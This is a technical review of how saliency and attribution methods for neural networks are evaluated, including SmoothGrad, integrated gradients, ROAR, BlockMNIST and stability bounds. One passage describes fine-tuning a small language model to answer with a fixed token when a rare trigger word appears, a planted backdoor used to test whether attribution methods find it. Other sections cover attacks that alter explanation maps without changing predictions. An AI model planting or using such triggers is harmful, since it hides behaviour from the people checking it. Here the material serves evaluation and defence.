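A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

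Guided backpropagation, which had given the sharpest maps in the original SmoothGrad experiments, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Plain gradient maps changed clearly in both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the label test. SmoothGrad probably depends on the weights too, since it estimates the gradient of the blurred network.

A map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues applied SmoothGrad and other methods to a single convolutional layer with one 3 × 3 filter, whose output is the sum of its ReLU units. The resulting maps resembled the output of an edge detector. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. When a map outlines a gazelle, the outline may therefore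 come from the network's architecture.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of an Inception v3 network, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape survives because the method multiplies average gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the original.

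"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" did not test expected gradients, which appeared a year later, but that method also multiplies gradients by a factor that depends on the input. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, its scores are $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the background examples. Pixels far from their average tend to get large positive or negative scores even if the weights are random. An expected gradients map displayed without signs could therefore show the object even if the network is untrained.

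Some researchers have ranked methods by how much their maps changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score in such a ranking. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for independent noise. Consistent with this, Adebayo and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.00027 between gradient maps and random maps, on a scale where identical maps score 1. A SmoothGrad map made from five noisy copies would therefore tend to score better than one made from 500, because its larger sampling error makes it less similar to any other map.

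Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. In a ResNet-34, shortcuts carry signals around each block of layers. After they randomised one layer near the output, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful map should not change much. Networks without shortcuts show a weaker effect, because parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers tend to dominate the layers above. Suppose one group of units has activations five times as large as those of an equally large group, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the first group's contribution is positive, the second group has only about a 6% chance of contributing at least as much.

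Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be scored only as pass or fail. Passing is also a low bar, since a method that computed the SmoothGrad map and then swapped its left and right halves would pass too.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deletion tests like those in the previous section are flawed because the network has never seen images with holes in them. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

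Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds in this retraining:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure their average accuracy on the damaged test images.

Deleting features in the order given by a good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and an edge filter as controls. They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. When they deliberately reversed the ranking and deleted the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the reversed ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative features.

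On ImageNet and two other photo datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages many maps, did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both a single map and the random ranking.

All three noisy methods start from the same gradients, so the difference must come from how they combine them. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies, so a pixel's average gradient has a typical sampling error of about a quarter of the gradient's standard deviation across copies. If the true averages are close to zero, ranking pixels by their estimated averages mostly ranks the sampling errors. The sign could also matter, because their formula for SmoothGrad keeps it. A ranking from most positive to most negative would put a pixel with a strongly negative gradient last, even though the network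 responds to it.

ROAR does not establish whether VarGrad succeeds because interactions identify the important pixels. Unlike SmoothGrad, VarGrad reflects pairwise derivatives, but it also reflects each feature's own curvature, and for a single ReLU unit it ranks features by the size of their weights.

Later runs confirmed that integrated gradients does badly on this test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concludes that satisfying completeness does not guarantee a good ranking. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels from CIFAR-10 images according to their integrated gradients scores did not lower the retrained network's accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. SmoothGrad-Squared no longer had the best result in every run. On CIFAR-100, the method proposed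 in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) lowered accuracy more than SmoothGrad-Squared did.

### What retraining can hide

The new network does not have to use the same features as the original. Suppose a network diagnoses X-rays from a hospital's label in the corner, and a correct map ranks that label as most important. Once the label is removed, the new network may learn to use the lungs instead, and if its accuracy holds up, the map gets a poor ROAR score.

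A second problem, mentioned in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, is that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network extra clues. For example, a method might delete the top-left pixel whenever the original network predicts "cat" and the top-right pixel whenever it predicts "dog", though neither pixel matters. The retrained network can then infer the class from which pixel is missing. This works on the test images too, because the original network classified them before the deletion. Rong and colleagues made this objection central to a revised test called ROAD in 2022.

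When a method's mask leaks information about the class, the new network becomes more accurate, which makes the method look worse. A random mask leaks nothing, so leaks can't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking, but they may partly explain why gradients and SmoothGrad did not.

A method can also score well because of the shape of its mask. When random pixels are removed, the neighbours that remain often reveal what was there. A solid hole of the same size removes more information, whether or not the original network used that part of the image. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, the two best methods had smooth maps, and smoothing the map of a third method, InputIBA, brought its result close to theirs. Mask shape could also explain part of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad if their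 high scores are more clustered than random ones. A useful control would be to delete pixels using masks from other images, which have realistic shapes but no connection to the image being tested.

ROAR also can't check how a method divides a joint effect. If the label is the exclusive or of two pixels, removing either one reduces accuracy to chance, so the ROAR result is the same whichever pixel the method ranks first.

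*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a test called DiffROAR. It trains one network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. For plain gradients in ordinary ResNets, the difference was negative on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. The pixels with the smallest gradients were therefore more useful for classification than those with the largest.

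The result was much better for networks with adversarial training, which teaches them to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool them. In three other architectures, keeping 20% of the pixels gave differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training, compared with roughly 15 with adversarial training. DiffROAR can also leak information, because the mask that keeps the bottom-ranked pixels may itself trace the object. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew where the information was.

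### Images with an uninformative half

Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, stacked in either order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and almost no predictions changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the square. A map of the features the networks used should therefore highlight the digit and not the square.

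Plain gradients highlighted both the digit and the square. So did integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, occlusion, and SmoothGrad at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. All these methods highlighted only the digit when it was always on top, and also when the network was adversarially trained, even if the digit's position varied. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the gradient map fell on the square, but showed the results for SmoothGrad and the other methods only as pictures.

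This effect is called feature leakage because the map for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. The network has to look for digits in both blocks, so drawing part of a 1 over the square could change the class score, and the slope there need not be zero. The slopes may well be correct, but they are not evidence that the network relied on the square.

A simplified version of the data, also by Shah and colleagues, shows what smoothing can and can't do here. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum $f = x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly. Take the input with $x_1 = 1$:

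| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Scores of $x_2$ to $x_5$, each |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, any noise level | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Expected gradients, whole dataset as background | 1 | 0 |
| Expected gradients, only the −1 class as background | 1.2 | 0.2 |

SmoothGrad can't separate the informative number from the other four, because the function treats all five alike. Expected gradients separates it by multiplying the slopes by differences from the background. But if all the background examples come from the other class, expected gradients also gives some credit to positions that are zero in this input. Shah and colleagues prove that a classifier with one hidden layer trained on this kind of data also has equally large gradients at every position where the signal can appear.

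On BlockMNIST, integrated gradients still highlighted the square. The square is not blank, so its pixels differ from a black baseline and can receive scores. Expected gradients has not been tested on this dataset. The method's background would include images with a digit where the image being explained has a square, so it could reasonably give the square credit for not being a digit.

The check with the blanked-out square is also incomplete, because the methods explain the class score, which may have changed even though the prediction didn't. The prediction stays the same as long as the correct class still has the highest score. Measuring how much the score changed would show how much of it to attribute to the square.

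### Small networks with hand-set weights

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, went further and set the weights of small networks by hand, so they knew the whole function. Several of these networks contain interactions. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature $c$ changes the weight of a continuous feature $x$, as a credit model might weight salary differently for older and younger applicants. In the conflict test, $c$ cancels the effect of $x$. Two more networks compute logical AND and OR.

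For each network, Lee and colleagues defined a correct score for every feature and measured the mean squared error of several methods against these scores. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same data. They did not test SmoothGrad, or expected gradients with many backgrounds. The closest methods they tested were gradient times input and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is the same as expected gradients with zero as the only background example. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its value at the baseline.

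| Method | Interaction, hand-set | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-set | Conflict, trained | AND, hand-set | OR, hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
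| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, linear fit | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| LIME, sparse fit | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Integrated gradients appears perfect on interactions and worse than Shapley values on conflicts. Both results depend on how Lee and colleagues defined the correct scores. In the interaction test, they first set $x$ to zero and credit $x$ with the change in output, then set $c$ to zero and credit $c$ with any remaining change. Suppose $x = 2$ and its weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. With $c = 1$, the output is 6, and setting $x$ to zero removes all of it, so $x$ gets 6 and $c$ gets 0.

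Here $x$ has an independent effect of 2, and the pair has a joint effect of 4. The definition gives the whole joint effect to $x$, so $x$ scores 6 and $c$ scores 0. Removing $c$ first would give $x$ a score of 2 and $c$ a score of 4. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving $x$ a score of 4 and $c$ a score of 2. In all three cases, the scores add up to 6.

The Shapley values therefore have an error of 0.073 mostly because they split the joint effect equally, while the test's correct scores assign all of it to one side. If the Shapley values counted as correct, integrated gradients would have the error of 0.073. If the correct scores came from removing $c$ first, integrated gradients would have an error of about 0.29, because its scores would be twice as far from the correct ones as the Shapley values are.

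The conflict test does remove $c$ first. Suppose the weight of $x$ is 1 when $c = 0$ and 0 when $c = 1$, so that $c$ cancels $x$ completely. With $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 0. Both features should score 0 under the interaction test's rule, but $x$ should score 2 and $c$ should score $-2$ under the conflict test's rule. The benchmark therefore has two correct answers for the same function and input.

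Integrated gradients gives both features 0 in the hand-set conflict network, which is why it does badly there. The conflict rule is arguably more informative, because two zeros don't show that the features cancel each other out, but this is a preference about what a score should convey. For AND and OR, the benchmark uses a different rule, which divides the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip.

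KernelSHAP's error on AND is 0.355, compared with 0.010 for the sampled Shapley values. This gap must come mainly from the estimation or the settings, such as too few samples, because KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model that, as Sarpong and Commey note, gives the exact Shapley values when it uses every combination of features. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that such models struggle with nonlinear functions.

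### One interaction, three networks

The zero error of integrated gradients also depends on how the network is built. For every $x$ between 0 and 10, the following three functions all return 0 when $c = 0$ and $x$ when $c = 1$. The table gives the scores of $(x, c)$ at $(1, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline for integrated gradients.

| Function | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 |
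|---|---|---|---|
| x·c | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| max(0, x) − max(0, x − 10c) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.37) |
| max(0, x + 10c − 10) | (0.09, 0.91) | (1, 10) | (0.58, 5.79) |

The benchmark's definition gives (1, 0) for all three functions, and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients matches the benchmark only for the second function. There, $c$ has enough weight to let $x$ through as soon as it rises above zero, so the slope in $c$ is zero along the whole line. In the third function, the unit switches on only for the last eleventh of the line, and $c$ gets most of the credit.

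The functions differ only where $c$ is a fraction, which never happens in the data. The difference still affects the gradients, much as half a book did in the study-room model. SmoothGrad does no better, because adding Gaussian noise to a yes-or-no feature produces values such as 0.7 and 1.4. Its score for $c$ ranges from 0.37 to 5.79 across three functions that give the same output for every real input in this range.

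In the trained networks, integrated gradients and the Shapley values had almost the same error on interactions, 0.084 and 0.074. The errors varied by about 0.07 between trials, so this difference is not meaningful. The trained networks also fitted their data imperfectly, so the intended scores are not exactly right for them under any rule.

A benchmark with hand-set weights could avoid these disputes by testing only whether two features interact. For a known function and specified inputs, that question has a definite answer, whereas how to divide a joint effect between the features is a matter of convention. SmoothGrad would fail this test on the pairs of functions described earlier, because their maps are identical and no threshold on the scores could separate them.

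### Transformers and a language model

Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients placed 95% of the total absolute score on or just around the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. The researchers suggest that the transformer lacks the built-in preference for local features that convolution provides. If so, the lower figure may describe the transformer correctly, because a network can respond to the background even when it is irrelevant to the label. In a second dataset, where the background helped predict the shape, the convolutional network's figure fell, as one would expect, to 53%.

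For text, they fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with one fixed token whenever the prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". They then measured what share of the positive scores went to that word. In a second version, they trained the response more aggressively, which reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems to 8%.

| Method | First version | More aggressive version |
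|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Integrated gradients came last in both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cause is its straight-line path, because the points between two word embeddings don't represent words. Expected gradients would have the same problem, and it would also need background prompts of the same length and a way to match their tokens to the original prompt's. SmoothGrad needs no baseline, but its noisy copies don't represent words either.

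The test favours the winning method, because training made the response depend on the presence of one word, which is what removing tokens measures. The test also includes no deliberate interaction between words. A version with two trigger words that work only together would test whether a method credits both, but it wouldn't settle how much credit each should get.

### Where the result depends on the test

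The tests can disagree widely about the same method. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation tests and did no better than chance in ROAR. Yet it clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, without retraining. Sarpong and Commey also report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The 18 benchmarks that favoured expected gradients all work by removing features, so their results also depend on how the features are removed.

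The results for signed SmoothGrad are more consistent. It responds to what the network has learned, but it was no better than the plain gradient at locating the features behind a prediction in either ROAR or BlockMNIST. Squaring the gradients helped in ROAR and usually helped in Mehrpanah and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, although their signed ranking was flawed.

SmoothGrad did much better when Torop and colleagues used it to predict a network's output at random points near an MNIST image. Its error was about 170 times smaller than the plain gradient's. This is consistent with the other results. Predicting nearby outputs requires the right average slopes, which SmoothGrad is designed to estimate, but a feature can have a large average slope without having contributed to the prediction. In the simplified BlockMNIST data, for example, SmoothGrad's scores predict every nearby output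 exactly but don't single out the one number that carries the label.

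## Does smoothing make attributions stable and hard to manipulate?

Because SmoothGrad averages slopes over a whole neighbourhood, its scores should not change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. An attribution method is stable if similar inputs with similar outputs get similar scores. Wang and colleagues express this as a limit on how fast the scores $g(x)$ can change:

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x' - x\|.$$

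A smaller $\lambda$ means more stable scores. The plain gradient of a ReLU network generally has no such limit, because it jumps at the boundaries between linear regions. In the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, moving from $(0.49, 0.49)$ to $(0.51, 0.51)$ raises the output from 0 to 0.02 but changes the gradient from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, each SmoothGrad score rises only from 0.47 to 0.53.

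### Why averaging limits the change

For two nearby inputs, SmoothGrad averages the same slopes with slightly different weights. With $p$ as the Gaussian density,

$$\mathrm{SG}(x') - \mathrm{SG}(x) = \int \nabla f(z)\,\big[p(z - x') - p(z - x)\big]\,dz.$$

If the gradient is never longer than $L$, the scores can change by at most $L$ times the total difference in weights. For two Gaussians whose centres are a distance $\delta$ apart, that total is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\delta/\sigma$, so

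$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x') - \mathrm{SG}(x)\| \le 0.8\,\frac{L\,\delta}{\sigma}.$$

Doubling the noise level halves the bound. Wang and colleagues prove a different version, for models whose output always lies between $-F$ and $F$. They write the second derivatives of the blurred model as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\!\top} - \sigma^2 I)\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Each of the two terms contributes at most $F/\sigma^2$, so $\lambda \le 2F/\sigma^2$ however steep the model is. Wang and colleagues also state that limiting the model's slopes makes the plain gradient stable, but the thresholded sum is a counterexample, because its slopes jump even though they never exceed 1.

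These guarantees cover only tiny changes to an image. Two gradients of length at most $L$ can't differ by more than $2L$, so the first bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below $2.5\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, that is a distance of 0.5. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is enough to move the image that far. The guarantees also assume infinitely many samples, while a map made from 50 noisy copies has sampling error. Whether smoothing helps against larger changes has to be tested.

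### Sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability and faithfulness separately. Their max-sensitivity is the largest distance between the map at the input and the map at any point within a chosen radius. Infidelity measures how badly the scores $\Phi$ predict the change in output when a perturbation $I$, drawn from a chosen distribution, is subtracted from the input:

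$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

If $I$ is independent Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad's scores have the lowest possible infidelity, for the same reason that they are the slopes of the best linear fit. Interactions keep this minimum above zero. For $x_1x_2$, the minimum equals the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained.

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing any attribution method gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around the input. This holds because the change in an average is at most the average of the changes. For infidelity, they prove that

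$$\mathrm{INFD}(\text{smoothed}) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \big(\text{average INFD of the original maps nearby}\big).$$

Both constants concern the errors made when using maps from nearby points to predict the model's response at $x$. $C_1$ measures how much the model's response varies around $x$, relative to the size of these errors. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, which is small when errors at different points have opposite signs. If $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, smoothing is guaranteed to help when $C_2$ is below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues allow $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but for any value above 1/4, $C_2$ would have to be negative, which is impossible because it is an average of squares. The theorem therefore needs $C_1 < 1/4$.

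The table shows what they measured. Except in the first row, the gradient is multiplied by the input's difference from a baseline.

| Method and dataset | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone, MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Gradient times difference, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Gradient times difference, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
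| Gradient times difference, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, MNIST | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing often cut sensitivity by about half or more, but it lowered infidelity by at most about a fifth, except in the first row. Yeh and colleagues write that both measures improved for every method and dataset, but the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed the same to two decimal places.

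Low sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. Yeh and colleagues point out that a map with the same scores for every input has zero sensitivity but explains nothing. Low infidelity can also come with high sensitivity. On ImageNet, the scores they designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but the highest sensitivity, 1.33.

They also tested whether people could use the maps. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and each network relied on only one of the two. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half the network used. Out of 32 answers per method, they got 15 right with plain gradients (47%), 16 with SmoothGrad (50%) and 17 with integrated gradients (53%), so none of these methods did noticeably better than chance. People were right 88% of the time with scores designed to minimise infidelity, but the perturbations used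 to define those scores were exactly the two halves of the image.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity by trying random changes. Wang and colleagues object that in a space with so many dimensions, random sampling can easily miss the changes that an adversary would find. An earlier paper by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had shown that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can alter its attribution map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice:

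1. Take an image, such as a dog, and a target map, such as the map of a cat photograph.
2. Replace ReLU with softplus, because the plain gradient of a ReLU network has no useful slope for the search to follow.
3. Adjust the dog image by gradient descent to bring its map closer to the target, with a penalty for any change in the network's output.
4. Test the finished image on the original ReLU network.

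They did this with a VGG-16 network and six attribution methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, using 100 ImageNet images per method. The maps closely resembled their targets, the changes to the images were hardly visible, and every classification stayed the same. In one example, the map showed text stating that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack requires access to the network's weights.

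Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface is strongly curved there. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient turns abruptly. For softplus networks, they prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. This limit is proportional to the sharpness of the softplus units, so less sharp units make the attribution map harder to manipulate.

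Some of this curvature reflects how the model works. Moving along the curve $x_1x_2 = 6$ from $(2, 3)$ to $(3, 2)$ leaves the product unchanged but changes its gradient from $(3, 2)$ to $(2, 3)$, which reverses the ranking of the features. SmoothGrad gives the same scores as the gradient here at any noise level, so its ranking reverses too. Removing this change would be a mistake, because each feature's effect depends on the value of the other. Smoothing is more useful against kinks and fast ripples, which can change the gradient's direction within a very short distance.

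Dombrowski and colleagues first applied SmoothGrad to images manipulated to distort the plain gradient map, and the original map reappeared as they increased the noise. They then attacked SmoothGrad directly. The resulting maps were mostly further from their targets than in attacks on the plain gradient, even though the images were changed as much or more. They describe SmoothGrad as "substantially more robust", but present the evidence as scatter plots without summary statistics. Computing the gradient with softplus units in the network gave similar protection with a single backward pass, but the resulting map explains a modified network.

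### Protection with and without retraining

Wang and colleagues attacked the top-ranked pixels in attribution maps for 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, as long as the predicted class stayed the same. The maps moved by an average cosine distance of 0.31 for the plain gradient, 0.25 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for SmoothGrad, where 0 means no change in direction. These averages are the paper's reported areas under the curve divided by 3, the width of its logarithmic scale of attack sizes.

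On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad offered little protection, with a distance of 0.21 compared with 0.23 for the plain gradient. The rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was lower for SmoothGrad (0.56) than for the plain gradient (0.62). All these comparisons used slopes multiplied by the image, which barely changes, so the maps may look more stable than the slopes are.

These attacks were probably not the strongest possible. An attack designed for integrated gradients should change the integrated gradients maps at least as much as one designed for the plain gradient. Yet attacks on the plain gradient moved those maps by 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 from direct attacks. The 0.27 comes from only 200 images, so the difference may be due to chance, but direct attacks on SmoothGrad also did no better than transferred ones. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks for 50 steps,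 while Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,500 against SmoothGrad.

Retraining the network helped more on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the largest curvature of the training loss, and compared this with adversarial training and with an existing penalty designed to stabilise integrated gradients. The table gives the average cosine distance after the same kind of attack:

| CIFAR-10 network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
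|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients penalty | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The last network has the most stable maps, but its training accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for the curvature penalty and 82.9% for adversarial training. A network that has learned little can easily have stable maps, since a network with a constant output has a gradient of zero everywhere. Retraining also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

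SmoothGrad can also be changed to come with a guarantee. Wang and colleagues mention Sparsified SmoothGrad, by Levine, Singla and Feizi, as a certifiably robust version. The weighting argument from earlier shows how to get a guarantee about top-ranked features. Suppose each noisy copy's map is reduced to marks, with 1 for features in its top 10% and 0 for the rest. A feature's average mark is then the probability that a noisy copy ranks it in the top 10%. If the input moves by $\delta$, this probability changes by at most $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$. A feature with an average of 0.9 therefore stays ahead of one with 0.3 for any change smaller than $0.75\sigma$. However, the marks discard the sizes of the slopes, so their average is no longer the gradient of the blurred model.

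### When noise moves the highlighted region

Averaging relies on the noisy maps mostly highlighting the same places. If each map has a sharp peak in a slightly different place, their average is a broad smear. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that this happens in weather forecasting. They used gradients to map how sensitive a network's forecast of rain around Paris was to high-altitude wind across France. Noise that raised the forecast error by less than 1% moved the map's centre of mass by 10 to 15 km on average. For five-hour forecasts, which the network makes one hour at a time by feeding its own output back in four times, the map's highest point moved by as much as 115 km.

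The evidence for movement is weaker than these distances suggest. The highest point of a speckled map can jump between two distant peaks of nearly equal height even if neither peak moves. Essafouri and colleagues also computed how to turn one map into another by moving its mass the least total distance, but that calculation treats any difference between the maps as movement, even when one peak shrinks while another grows. They propose max pooling as one mechanism, since it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, but the network they tested shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions instead.

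WassersteinGrad takes the absolute values of each noisy map, scales them to sum to 1, and finds the map that requires the least total transport to match all of them, where transport is the mass moved times the squared distance. If two noisy maps each have a single spike, 10 km apart, SmoothGrad returns two spikes of half the height, while an exact version of WassersteinGrad returns one spike midway between them. The single spike is sensible if both original spikes come from one weather system whose position is uncertain, but if they come from two separate causes, the method highlights a place the forecast may not be sensitive to at all.

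The methods were about equally faithful on 100 heavy-rain events. The test masked top-ranked locations and compared the effect on the forecast with that of random masks. For forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762, SmoothGrad 0.757 and VarGrad 0.740, with standard errors of up to 0.017. VarGrad's maps were more concentrated than SmoothGrad's, but their pattern was slightly less stable (instability of 3.0 versus 2.6).

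WassersteinGrad's clearer advantage is stability. For forecasts one hour ahead, Essafouri and colleagues report that its pattern instability was about 21 times lower than SmoothGrad's, which was 2.1. But in a separate run on 25 events with the settings they chose, WassersteinGrad's instability was 0.35, which suggests a sixfold reduction. A variant that multiplies the result by the plain gradient, to recover the signs and sharpen the map, had an instability of 3.63 in that run, worse than SmoothGrad's.

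Part of the stability comes from blurring. WassersteinGrad has a setting that makes the transport calculation faster but spreads out the result. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.1 reduced instability from 0.45 to 0.06, but also reduced a measure of the map's concentration from 0.33 to 0.20. A uniform map would score 0 on both measures.

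## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

The experiments so far tested particular networks at particular settings. Several theorems apply more generally, limiting what anyone can infer from attribution scores when the model could be any member of a broad class. The best known is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns someone who uses the scores for one prediction to infer how the output would change if a feature changed. If the attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of models is rich enough, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

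### Same score, opposite responses

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores. Linearity here concerns models that are sums of one-feature parts, $f = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, and requires each feature's score to be the score of its own part. In such models the two conditions determine every score:

$$a_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\,[f_i(x'_i)].$$

The formula contains the value of $f_i$ at the input and its average over the background, but not its slope at the input.

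Linearity in the usual sense, where the scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores, would not be enough. For example, with two features, a rule could give feature 1 half the total plus $\partial_1 f$ and feature 2 half the total minus $\partial_1 f$. This rule is complete and linear in the usual sense, but its scores reveal the slope. Expected gradients meets the stronger condition because it also gives unused features a score of zero.

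For a one-feature example, take the input $x = 1$, the baseline 0 and these two models:

| | Model A: x | Model B: 3x − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 1 | −0.98 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 1 | −0.37 |
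| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

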